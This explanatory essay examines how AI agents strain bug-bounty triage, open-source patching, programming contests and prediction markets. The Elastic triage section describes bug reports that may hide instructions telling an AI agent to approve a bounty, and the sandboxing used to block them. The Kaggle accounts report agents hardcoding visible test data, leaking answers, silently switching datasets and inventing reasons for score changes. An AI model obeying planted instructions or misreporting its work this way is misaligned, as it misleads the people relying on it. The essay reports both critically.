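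Curl's maintainers can't ignore real flaws either. They have a reputation to protect, and some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Stenberg objects to people who tell him to "ignore the slop", because by this autumn the reports were mostly accurate and leaving real flaws in place would hurt users. He can, however, reject more of the far-fetched reports. AI tools now try combinations of curl's options that no real application would use, and the project has gradually become stricter about which of the results it counts as vulnerabilities. Its confirmed rate for late 2026 therefore isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

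Since 26 October curl has also handled flaws of low or medium severity in public. Anyone who finds one is supposed to post it on curl's GitHub page, where a maintainer marks it for assessment and anybody can comment, dispute the severity or propose a fix. Only high and critical flaws stay private on HackerOne. Over 90% of the reports from the last few years would have belonged in public under this rule.

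Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work of handling reports, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. Researchers already run their AI tools over every fix that curl publishes, looking for mistakes in it or similar flaws nearby, and he would rather they did so before the release. Reporters can also see what others have found, which might reduce duplicates. But attackers can read about a flaw weeks before most users get the fix. Curl's maintainers accept that risk for minor flaws because they can no longer keep up with the reports in private.

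## Can checking and fixing keep pace?

Curl's maintainers could close their report form for a month, but HackerOne serves about 1,300 organisations and has to keep up with incoming reports. A sponsor can fall behind in triage, which means checking reports, or in remediation, which means fixing confirmed flaws and releasing the fixes. A platform can hire more analysts for triage, but remediation usually needs people who know the product's code.

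### How two platforms describe the same month

Rice writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and that about 25% of reports were valid throughout the rise. Bugcrowd seems to have had a much worse month, telling Computing that submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks and that most were false or low quality.

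The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If 25% of HackerOne's reports are valid, most are invalid, so Bugcrowd's complaint applies there too. Although the confirmed rate held steady, Rice's figures imply that invalid reports rose from about 20,000 in March 2025 to 35,000 in March 2026, so reviewers had about 15,000 more to read than a year earlier.

A short burst of mostly false reports can also be hard to see in a yearly figure. Suppose a platform normally gets 100 reports a week, 25 of them real. For three weeks, people with automated scanners send an extra 300 reports a week, 15 of them real. During those weeks, volume quadruples and the confirmed rate drops from 25% to 10%, but the rate for the whole year is still 22%.

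The mix of customers also affects the size of the surge. HackerOne says the surge hit public programmes harder than private ones. Open-source projects also get more duplicates, because several people run the same tools over the same code. If Bugcrowd has more of these customers than HackerOne, it would see a worse surge, but neither company publishes enough to check.

HackerOne's report volume has kept growing. In the third quarter it was 130% higher than a year earlier, even though HackerOne began requiring identity verification for bounty submissions during that quarter. Triage seems to have kept up. In October, HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a platform with enough staff and software can handle the increase.

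### How automated triage works

Much of that software follows roughly the same steps as a human analyst, starting with a search for duplicates and a check that the sponsor's rules cover the product. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes a tool that lets an AI assistant do both and then draft a decision. Duplicates can be hard to match because two people can describe the same flaw in completely different words. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a system for the software company Splunk that treats two reports as duplicates only if they share a root cause and affect the same operation; a looser rule would cause real flaws to be dismissed as duplicates.

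The software then has to decide whether the reported behaviour is a flaw. Elastic tells its agent to consider who the attacker would be and what access they already have. For example, an administrator who can already read every file gains nothing from a trick that reveals one. Some of Elastic's products also contact outside web addresses by design, which a general-purpose model may mistake for a vulnerability. Elastic improved accuracy most by telling the agent how often staff had accepted each type of report. The agent rejects roughly 70% of reports at this stage.

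For some of the rest, the agent tries to reproduce the flaw. It installs a fresh copy of the product on a temporary machine, which shuts down within 30 minutes, and follows the reporter's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. Many of the others fail because the reporter tested an old version. Elastic is deliberately running a stranger's attack, and the report may contain hidden instructions telling the agent to approve a bounty, so the agent can't contact the reporter or approve anything.

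Models are most easily swayed when they score severity. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the report's own language without checking it. Now a second agent scores each report before it sees the first agent's answer. Models also tend to exaggerate the flaws they find. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

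Companies differ most in how much of the final review they leave to people. Elastic has an engineer make every final decision, and Bugcrowd says its staff review every submission that its automated triage handles. HackerOne's agents process nearly half of all reports and close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the report.

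### What a filter loses

Suppose a sponsor receives 1,000 reports, of which 250 are real. Its filter keeps 95% of the real reports and rejects 90% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Passed to a person | about 237 | 75 | about 312 |
| Rejected | about 13 | 675 | about 688 |

If each check takes an hour, the filter saves 688 hours, and about three in four of the reports that reach an engineer are real. But the filter also loses about 13 real flaws. One of them could be serious, and the sponsor won't know which rejected reports to recheck. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) gives a value of $200,000 for the macOS exploit that Apple's cap delayed.

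The same filter does worse on a mix of reports like curl's in 2025. If 50 of 1,000 reports were real, it would pass about 48 real ones and 95 false ones, so two in three of the reports reaching an engineer would still be false.

Appeals could recover the 13. If all 13 reporters appeal, along with one in ten of those who sent false reports, the sponsor has about 80 more reports to check and still saves about 600 hours. But an agent can write an appeal as easily as a report, and if every rejected reporter appeals, a person still has to read all 1,000 reports. Under HackerOne's rule, a comment is enough to bring in a person. This is fair to honest researchers, but the rule may need a limit once operators automate the comments.

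Elastic publishes more about its errors than the others do, and its system falls well short of this imaginary filter. The system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports, but where three in four reports are false, a program that rejected everything would agree with people 75% of the time. On a sample of 300 reports that Elastic used to tune the system, accuracy reached 84% and precision 68%, meaning that people had accepted 68% of the reports the system marked for acceptance.

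Elastic doesn't say what share of real reports the system kept, but we can calculate it from the two figures if we assume how many reports were real. If 250 in 1,000 were real, the system would pass 170 real reports and 80 false ones, and would reject the other 80 real ones. That is six times as many lost flaws as in the example. The result depends heavily on the assumption: with 300 real reports in 1,000, the system would reject only about 35 of them. Either way, Elastic is right to have an engineer make the final decision.

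The system costs about $2 a report and is still worth having as an assistant, because an engineer who reads its analysis can decide in a few minutes instead of 30 to 60. Nitu reports that Splunk's system proposed a verdict up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which took two or three hours.

HackerOne says its agents match or beat human analysts on simple cases, but gives no error rate. Nitu mocks requests for "99% confidence" by asking what the 99% would measure, but doesn't publish an error rate either. None of these companies cites an independent test. Small errors would matter at HackerOne's scale. Half of March's volume is about 23,000 reports, so if 1% of the reports its agents handled were real flaws that they wrongly closed, researchers would have to file 230 appeals a month to reopen them.

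### The disputed backlog of unfixed flaws

HackerOne's figures on fixes conflict. Rice writes that sponsors were fixing about 19% more flaws than a year earlier. Aggarwal and Singh's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* uses data from the same platform for the year to March 2026 and finds that monthly fixes fell by about 46%.

| HackerOne source | Period | Flaws fixed | Confirmed but unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
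| Rice | March 2026 against a year earlier | Up 19% | Record high |
| Aggarwal and Singh | Year to March 2026 | Down 46% a month | Up more than 21-fold |
| HackerOne's 2026 report | 2024 to 2026 | Not given | Up 131% |

Aggarwal and Singh were surprised because the average time to fix a flaw had dropped by 80%. They conclude that teams got faster at each fix but put less effort into fixing overall. That's possible, but the way they grouped the data could produce the same pattern.

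On a hypothetical platform where nothing changes all year, sponsors receive 100 confirmed flaws every month, fix 40 of them within the month, and fix another 5 of them in each later month. At the end of March, an analyst groups the flaws by the month they arrived. Sponsors have fixed 95 of the flaws from last April but only 40 of those from March, so monthly fixes seem to have fallen by 58%. The April fixes took four months on average and the March ones two weeks, because the slow fixes for March haven't happened yet. If the analyst adds up the flaws still unfixed, starting with those that arrived in April, the running total rises from 5 for April to 390 by March, a 78-fold increase.

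Aggarwal and Singh don't say how they assigned fixes to months, so this is only a guess. The guess would also explain why, in their data, sponsors had resolved over 83% of critical flaws at the start of the year and under 40% at the end. The 2026 report's figure of 131% seems the most believable of the three, and it still means the backlog more than doubled in two years.

HackerOne also has a commercial interest in this data because it sells a validation service. Both posts end with a link to the service, and HackerOne used Rice's figures to launch it. Validation spares engineers from false reports but doesn't fix flaws, so a sponsor's backlog will grow if it confirms flaws faster than it fixes them. HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders, who didn't have to be its customers, points the same way as its other data. In the survey, 70% said confirmed flaws were reaching them faster than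 their teams could fix them.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic reports the flaws its models find in open-source software and lists them in a public ledger, hiding most details until maintainers have had time to respond. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported.

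Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. KIberblick found that VulnCheck counted only entries the ledger labels "fixed", while Anthropic counts every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how much has been fixed. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

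Even 12% is low, but the share patched has risen from 6% on 22 May, when Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Since then the totals have grown by about 21 reports and three patches a day. Many of the reports are recent, so maintainers have had little time to fix the flaws. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying in the spring that it probably misses some patches released without a public notice, but also that its reports add to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

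Another criticism in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is weaker. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates still reflect badly on Anthropic, though for a different reason: it says it had already reported many of them to maintainers, so volunteers were reading about the same flaw twice from the same sender.

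Anthropic is behind on triage too. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those as real, counting duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". OSS-Scanner avoids this bottleneck by sending reports to willing projects without human review, so the maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic's contractors. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

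KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has sent 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. A sample of 15 projects is too small to show that careful checking explains the fix rate, and KIberblick is describing its own work. But each project received only eight reports on average, which a maintainer can handle.

### Paying for fixes

If fixing is the bottleneck, sponsors could move some of their money to fixes. The Internet Bug Bounty already spent a fifth of its budget on them. In August, Anthropic announced a fund for open-source security that will give grants for patching live flaws, automating scans and patches, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). The $35 million fund consists of credits, which presumably buy use of Anthropic's models. They would help maintainers generate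 patches but wouldn't pay them for the time spent reviewing those patches.

A bounty for patches could easily make the work worse, because maintainers have to review the bad ones too. Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a fix and *r* hours to review one from outside, and a share *q* of outside patches is good enough to use. The maintainer reviews 1/*q* patches on average before finding a good one, so outside patches save time only when

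r/q < w, or equivalently q > r/w.

If a fix takes six hours to write and two to review, at least one patch in three has to be good for reviewing patches to save time. At one in five, the maintainer spends ten hours on reviews to avoid six hours of writing, before paying any reward. OSS-Scanner's patches for curl were probably good too rarely to save time, since the maintainers more often had to write the fix themselves.

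A sponsor that pays only for patches it adopts could also hold back part of the money until the fix has held up for a few months in use. That would put the risk of a bad patch on its author, but it wouldn't pay the maintainer for reviewing patches that fail. It would make more sense to pay the maintainers, who know the code, have to look after it anyway, and have no reason to overload themselves with submissions.

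Rice advises sponsors that find the same mistake in dozens of places to remove them all with one change instead of fifty separate patches. A bounty paid per patch would also pay more for the fifty patches than for the single change. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to pay by the number of flaws each change removes, and somebody would have to count them.

### Who checks the patches

AI can already write patches in bulk, as OpenAI's search of Linux showed. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure consultancy, argues that this won't make fixing vulnerabilities much faster until people can trust automated tests, because a person still has to confirm that each patch doesn't break something else. For example, a patch that stops an attack can also prevent a hospital's old equipment from connecting.

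Some of the review can be automated. Splunk's system checks whether a fix works, tries to get around it, and reports the flaw as fixed, partly fixed or not fixed. Two AI reviewers work separately, and the system gives no verdict if they can't settle a disagreement. Whether the attack still works has a definite answer that software can test. Automation helps much less in finding out whether users depend on the old behaviour, since many of them run the software in ways that no test covers. Curl's 200 automated test jobs make outside code changes manageable, and a project with few tests would have to check far more by hand.

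For now, AI-written patches shift work from writing to review. This helps when the patch is short and the tests are thorough, but makes things worse for old code that only one volunteer understands. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and Anthropic's count of 629 patches includes some that few people have installed.

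## Do contest results still measure skill?

Contests scored by software avoid most of the checking that overwhelms security teams, and a sponsor that only wants the best solution should gain from cheap agents. But a contest meant to rank people, or to give them a reason to practise, will struggle to do either if first place goes to whoever ran the most agents.

### How much effort a prize attracts

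Economists often use a simple model of contests that goes back to Gordon Tullock. Suppose n entrants compete for one prize V, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everybody's total effort. If entrant i spends x_i dollars on effort and the total is S, entrant i makes on average

V·x_i/S − x_i.

Extra spending raises the chance of winning by less and less, because it also adds to the total. Entrant i stops when another dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of expected prize money, which happens when V(S − x_i)/S² = 1. If all the entrants are equal, S is n times x, and each of them spends

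x = V(n − 1)/n².

When two entrants compete for a $10,000 prize, each spends $2,500. When a hundred compete, each spends only $99, but total spending rises from $5,000 to $9,900. The larger contest therefore suits a sponsor who wants many different ideas better than one who needs a single deep solution.

Agents don't change these sums if they help everyone equally. Entrants who get ten times as much done per dollar still spend $99 each, so the sponsor gets ten times the work and everyone's chances stay the same. The ranking changes when agents help some entrants more than others. Suppose one of two entrants has to spend ten times as much as the other to get the same amount of work done. According to the model, both spend about $826, so the efficient one gets ten times as much done and the other has about a 9% chance of winning. If an agent then brings both down to the same cost, the weaker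 entrant's chance rises to 50%, and we can't learn from the result which of them used to be better.

The model assumes that entrants know each other's costs, care only about the one prize, and have a chance of winning that rises smoothly with effort. Contests with an exact scoring program are harsher, because a slightly better entry always beats a slightly worse one. The model also leaves out medals, practice and job offers, which clearly matter a lot. If 6,000 equal teams competed for an illustrative $50,000 prize, the model predicts that each would put in about $8 worth of effort, whereas real teams work for months.

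### Entrants who no longer write code

The most detailed accounts of competing with agents come from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. In March 2026, entrants in one of its Playground contests, which people enter mainly for practice, had to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. Kaggle scored each entry by how often it rated a customer who left as more likely to leave than one who stayed. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that the winner used GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which generated over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The final entry combined 150 of the 850 resulting prediction models in four layers.

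A person guided the agents throughout. The order of work came from a playbook for experienced Kaggle competitors: study the data, build simple models, improve the inputs, then combine everything. The account doesn't give the cost or show how the same person would have done without agents. NVIDIA also has an interest in the story, because it makes the kind of chips these experiments run on.

Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* describes more problems with agents in a later contest, which involved predicting the geology around boreholes. Agents wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code over three months, and the team came 93rd of more than 6,000. Claude kept trying to hardcode the three test wells that entrants could see, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden ones for scoring. The agents also let information about the answers leak into the training data, switched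 datasets without mentioning it, and confidently made up reasons why a score had changed. Mistakes like these often produce excellent scores on the entrant's own computer but poor ones on the hidden test, so a competitor who believed the agents would probably have finished much lower.

Another competitor, darragh, came third of 3,000 in a contest to translate 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English. *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks — and Still Placed 3rd on Kaggle* counts about 10,600 messages from darragh to the agent and 267,000 back, though some belonged to other projects. That comes to 153 instructions a day, a full-time workload. darragh chose the sources, set the quality thresholds and decided what to try next, while a teammate worked on the model's performance. One of the most useful steps was the dull work of correctly formatting the markers for gaps in the text of broken tablets,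 which lifted the team into the top 20.

Without supervision, darragh's agent made plausible but wrong choices, such as using a text-matching tool a hundred times slower than the alternative. To prevent repeats, darragh recorded the lessons in a file of standing instructions, which grew to 681 lines. Checking the agent's work also took time every day.

All three accounts suggest that people still made a difference by choosing and checking instead of typing. But the accounts come from people who did well. Thousands of others presumably used the same tools, finished in the middle and wrote nothing about it, so we can't tell how much good direction helps. Jean-François Puget, a veteran Kaggle competitor whom darragh quotes, thinks the era of manual competing on Kaggle is over but the fully automated one hasn't started, and he calls the present "an interesting middle ground".

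### Contests that agents win alone

Agents working without human direction already win contests that last only a few hours. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs algorithm contests, where a program must compute exact answers quickly, and heuristic contests, where it looks for the best plan it can find for a problem such as a delivery route. On 14 December 2025, an agent from Sakana AI, a Tokyo research company, beat all 804 human entrants in a four-hour heuristic contest. The task was to plan production with machines that build other machines. The agent called two commercial models 4,773 times, and the run cost around $1,300. The problem's author had expected language models to struggle and was stunned that the agent found a method nobody had anticipated when the problem was set.

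One contest is a small sample, though, so anyone who judges an agent or a person by a single win is likely to overrate them. The winning agent's rating over all its AtCoder contests put it only 66th among active users.

OpenAI's result at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026 is harder to attribute to luck. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division. For the rematch the organisers chose a problem that they thought would favour humans, and OpenAI's system won easily. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300 (The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI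 beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026)). Problem D took it about three hours, and it solved problem E after that. Neither article gives the cost of the run.

AI systems had already performed at or near the top of student contests a year earlier. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Willison notes that OpenAI and Google had both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. At the 2025 olympiad for school programmers, OpenAI's system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI's 2024 entry had narrowly missed a bronze medal.

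These results didn't affect anyone's ranking, because the organisers knew which entrant was the AI. But they show how much someone could gain by cheating with AI. If 50 of the 1,000 people in an online contest secretly used a system like OpenAI's, the best honest entrant would finish 51st.

### AtCoder's attempts to draw a line

AtCoder has rewritten its rules several times to prevent that. In October 2025 it extended its ban on generative AI to its hardest algorithm contests. The ban covers code completion, the feature that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, because AtCoder could not clearly separate harmless suggestions from solutions. Contestants also may not deliberately use the AI summaries above search results. They may still use AI to translate the problem, with a prompt AtCoder supplies.

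The heuristic contests had looser rules. Entrants could ask a chatbot for ideas or code, but couldn't set it to improve a program repeatedly on its own. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that by July 2026 some chat services ran such loops in response to an ordinary request, so an entrant could break the rule without knowing it. From 29 August AtCoder banned conversational AI in the short heuristic contests too, though it still permits a few named code-completion tools because the contest programs are long and tedious to type.

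AtCoder doesn't expect this arrangement to last. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) predicts that few people will write large amounts of code without AI, and says that banning another feature each time the tools improve isn't a desirable long-term approach. AtCoder plans separate divisions for its long contests, one for humans only and one for people using AI.

People compete from home, so enforcement depends mostly on their honesty. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) threatens to suspend accounts and, if AtCoder detects many clear violations, to block groups of users and take legal action. None of AtCoder's three announcements gives a number of suspensions. If someone runs a chatbot on a second laptop, the only trace in the submitted program is code that may look too good for that person's record. People who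 compete for fun have little reason to cheat, and AtCoder may be right to trust most of them, but an employer who hires by AtCoder rating should be more careful.

Contests held in one room can do more to limit AI use. At a regional ICPC contest at Ateneo de Manila University, teams work on identical machines that the organisers supply, and can't bring their own keyboards to the contest floor (Ateneo ICPC's *Contest Rules*). Ad HOC, a 2026 optimisation contest at Eindhoven University of Technology, lets each team member bring one laptop but bars paid services, cloud platforms and outside computing power. Those rules exclude the leading AI models but may still allow a small downloaded one, since open-source tools are permitted.

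### Contests that expect agents

The organisers of the ICFP Programming Contest, an annual three-day event for teams, decided to allow agents but set a task that would be awkward for them. Royalty (2026) writes in *I'm running a programming contest* that it wouldn't be satisfying if the winning strategy were to leave an agent running unwatched for 72 hours. For the July 2026 contest, the organisers invented a two-dimensional programming language called littleman, in which little men walk across the page, carrying out instructions and exchanging data through pipes that the programmer draws. No model could have seen littleman programs in training, and the layout requires spatial reasoning.

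Contestants' later accounts suggest that the design worked fairly well. About 40 of some 268 teams solved every problem. A team that used only AI came 23rd, although its main author spent much of one day at a pool, and a team that wrote most of its code by hand came 24th. Someone who used no AI finished around the middle. So an agent with little supervision could beat most of the field without winning, though these are only three entries. The organisers will have to invent something else next year because the language will no longer be new.

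OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest to find both ideas and people to hire. Entrants had to build the best language model they could within 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight high-end chips. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks, and that the vast majority mentioned using agents.

Many entries were small changes to the current leader. OpenAI found this useful because good ideas spread quickly, and it praised one entrant for combining earlier improvements cleanly. But when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. Even with software scoring, people still need to check entries if entrants can bend the rules. On some days hundreds of submissions came in, so OpenAI had to build a triage bot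 to choose which ones its staff should inspect.

Copying matters more to the ranking than to the product. If a hundred people each make a small improvement to the leading entry, OpenAI gets a better model, but the top-ranked contestant may be whoever made the last change. OpenAI still says the contest revealed people with "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". It hasn't published how it identified them or how well any of them did in a job.

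Other organisers avoid the comparison. VerifyThis, a contest in proving that programs are correct, gave a separate award in 2026 for the most impressive use of AI (VerifyThis, *Latest Awards*). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, for school pupils, set up a separate track for models in August 2026. According to IOAI (2026), models received the same tasks as the pupils but had their own ranking and medals. People could start a run and restart a crashed service but couldn't correct or improve an answer, so the track compared models and the software around them rather than the people directing them. The jury gave medals only to models whose results it could reproduce, so a company's unreleased model could appear in the ranking but not win a medal.

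### Limits on computing

AtCoder's other reason for banning AI from short contests was that expensive plans buy better models, longer reasoning and more attempts. In the contest model, a company for which publicity makes a win worth $100,000 spends about $8,260, while an equally able student who wants the $10,000 prize spends about $830. The student then wins one time in eleven, the same odds as if the student's effort cost ten times as much. Anyone who saw only the results would conclude that the company had better people. XBOW's first place on HackerOne may also reflect spending rather than skill, because XBOW spent more on computing than it earned in bounties.

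If the organiser limits each side to $500, both spend the full $500 and have an even chance. For when AI becomes cheap enough, AtCoder is considering offering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and banning all other AI services during contests.

ARC Prize has already tested limits on the models and computing power that contest entries can use, and has done so on a large scale. Its contests on Kaggle use puzzles that people find easy and computers have found hard. The ARC-AGI-2 track uses visual puzzles, and the ARC-AGI-3 track uses small video games without instructions. Entries run on Kaggle's machines without internet access, so they can't use models offered only as online services. Winners must also publish their code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had four modest chips for twelve hours on one track and a single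 larger chip for nine hours on the other.

Much of the work in that entry went into making a big open model fit. The model has 176 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), so the design removes some parts, stores others at very low precision and moves part of the working memory off the chip. The system scored 87% and 76% on the public leaderboards, which Frieder credits to many separate choices rather than a single trick. Those choices certainly took skill, and a large budget on the day of the contest couldn't have replaced it.

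The limit didn't make the contest easy to win with money or lead to poor results. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the final hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a different set of games, in a run that cost $26,000 and had no such limit (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The comparison is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 81.2% on the standard test.

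A cap on the final run doesn't limit the computing used in preparation. One of Frieder's entries on each track used weights already trained by reinforcement learning (repeated practice with rewards), and Kaggle doesn't count that computing towards the twelve hours. Parameter Golf's ten-minute limit likewise didn't restrict how many ten-minute trials an entrant ran beforehand. The cloud company Runpod partly offset this by giving away $1 million of computing, or about $1,000 per participant if shared equally.

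Entrants also depend on which free models are available. In June, Tufa Labs won an interim ARC prize with a small open model. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. Hand-made tools had hurt its performance. The third-placed entrant built an elaborate framework but got its best score with all the added components switched off.

The computing limit didn't put people off. In 2025, ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. In 2026 it received 98,208 from 8,466, though across two Kaggle contests instead of one and with more prize money. Entries per team barely changed, from about 10 to about 12, so most of the growth came from new teams. Software could score all of these entries. The number of research papers also rose, from 90 to 708, and too many of those would be a bigger problem because people have to judge them.

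The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 contest for agents that play Pokémon, shows what else organisers can do at little expense. Its *Official Competition Rules* allow one account per person and five submissions a day for each team. Winners have to hand over code that reproduces the result and attend a workshop in person to receive sponsors' awards. More contests should also copy a rule from the AI olympiad, which expects organisations to publish the money, time and tokens each model used, and uses these figures to break ties on quality.

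### What a high rank shows now

In *Reflection on CMIMC Programming*, Mark (2026) describes his results over three years in a student contest at Carnegie Mellon University. He came second in 2024, when he wrote the code himself, and first in 2025, when a chatbot wrote most of it. In 2026 he came first again without touching the code during the contest. That he stayed near the top while the work changed so much suggests ability still matters, though one person's record is a small test. He may also have spent more than his rivals. He says his spending on AI was "honestly quite high" and that he doesn't know how much of the win it explains.

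In one of Mark's two tasks in 2026, teams had to reconstruct incomplete images. Mark thought about it for around two hours, decided with a teammate that their program shouldn't cooperate with other teams, found the largest file the judge would accept and told Claude to train a model of that size. Those were good decisions, and an agent did the rest. In the other task, a trading game, the team spent hours on theory, then let AI cross-breed strategies until the programs were hundreds of lines long and nobody on the team understood them. They submitted several of the best. It's hard to say what skill that second result measured, other than a willingness to let the AI keep cross-breeding strategies.

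For now, a high place in a contest that lasts weeks is decent evidence of good judgement in directing agents, though it also reflects spending to an unknown degree. In a contest of a few hours, agents need so little direction that a ranking open to AI would mostly compare models and budgets. The ICFP contest is a partial exception because its unfamiliar language gave people more to contribute. Organisers who want to know what people can do alone have to ban AI and watch the contestants.

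Even the advantage of directing agents well may not last. NVIDIA has released a free plugin that lets an agent research a Kaggle contest, reproduce other people's work and submit entries from plain-language requests. If thousands of people use it, many entries will be almost equally good, and luck will decide their ranking. If 1,000 equally good entries have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the top entry will typically score about 0.3 points above the average. On a crowded leaderboard, that can look like a convincing win.

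Organisers could test how much spending matters by randomly giving half of 200 volunteers $50 of AI credit and the other half $500, then running the same contest for both groups. If the $500 group took most of the top places, the ranking would largely measure spending. If the people with the best past records did well in both groups, the ranking would still measure something about the contestants themselves. AtCoder would be well placed to try this if it introduces its official AI service, because it would control the credit and already has years of ratings from before contestants used agents.

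By asking a contest winner for an hour about why the entry works, an employer could tell, without an experiment, whether the winner directed the agents or only paid for them. Mark says his team would have struggled to explain the trading game.

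## Do prediction-market prices still carry information?

Prediction markets don't need triage or interviews, because traders lose their own money when they are wrong. In a contest, by comparison, an employer may have to question the winner to learn whether the entry took any skill. Cheap agents can't flood a market with free guesses as they can a bug bounty, but they can still change who makes money and how many separate opinions a price reflects.

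### Why a price can stand for a probability

If a share pays $1 when an event happens, someone who puts the chance at 70% should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for it. At a price of 60 cents, people who think the chance is higher than 60% buy shares and push the price up, while people who think it is lower bet on "No" and push it down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

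That balance isn't necessarily the average opinion. Suppose all traders have the same amount of money and bet everything. At a price of 60 cents, 60% of them have bet on "Yes". Those traders must put the chance at 60% or more, while the others could put it anywhere from zero to 60%. The average belief could therefore be as low as 36% (0.6 × 0.6) or as high as 84%. The economist Charles Manski raised this objection in 2006. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) pairs it with the more reassuring result that the price equals the average belief if opinions are spread symmetrically and traders limit their stakes in a particular cautious way.

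Real prices are much more accurate than in Manski's worst case. Bürgi and colleagues checked more than 300,000 Kalshi prices up to April 2025 and found that events happened roughly as often as the prices implied, and that prices became more accurate as a market neared its close. The main exception was long shots. People who bought shares for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so a 5-cent price usually far overstates the chance of the event.

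### What a correct forecast earns

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, in which traders called makers post offers and others, called takers, accept them. In May 2025, a Kalshi trader could bet 32 cents that April's US inflation figure would exceed 0.3%, or 72 cents that it wouldn't. The two prices add up to $1.04, and the 4 cents above the $1 payout is the cost of trading at once instead of waiting for a better offer. Only $33.60 worth of shares was available at 32 cents.

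Most markets attract little money. Of the 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and early March 2026, half had a trading volume of $5,817 or less, according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). If nobody posts an offer, someone with useful information can't trade on it.

An automated market maker avoids this problem by using a formula that always quotes a price, with a sponsor covering any losses. In the best-known version, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, the traders' total payments depend on

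C = b·ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of "Yes" and "No" shares sold so far. A trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. The price of "Yes" is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

Suppose b is $100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50% and C is 100·ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% buys "Yes" shares until the price reaches 60%. That takes 100·ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares, and raises C to $91.63, so the trader pays about $22.30. If the true chance is 60%, the shares will pay out $24.33 on average, a profit of about $2. If it is 50%, the trader loses about $2 on average.

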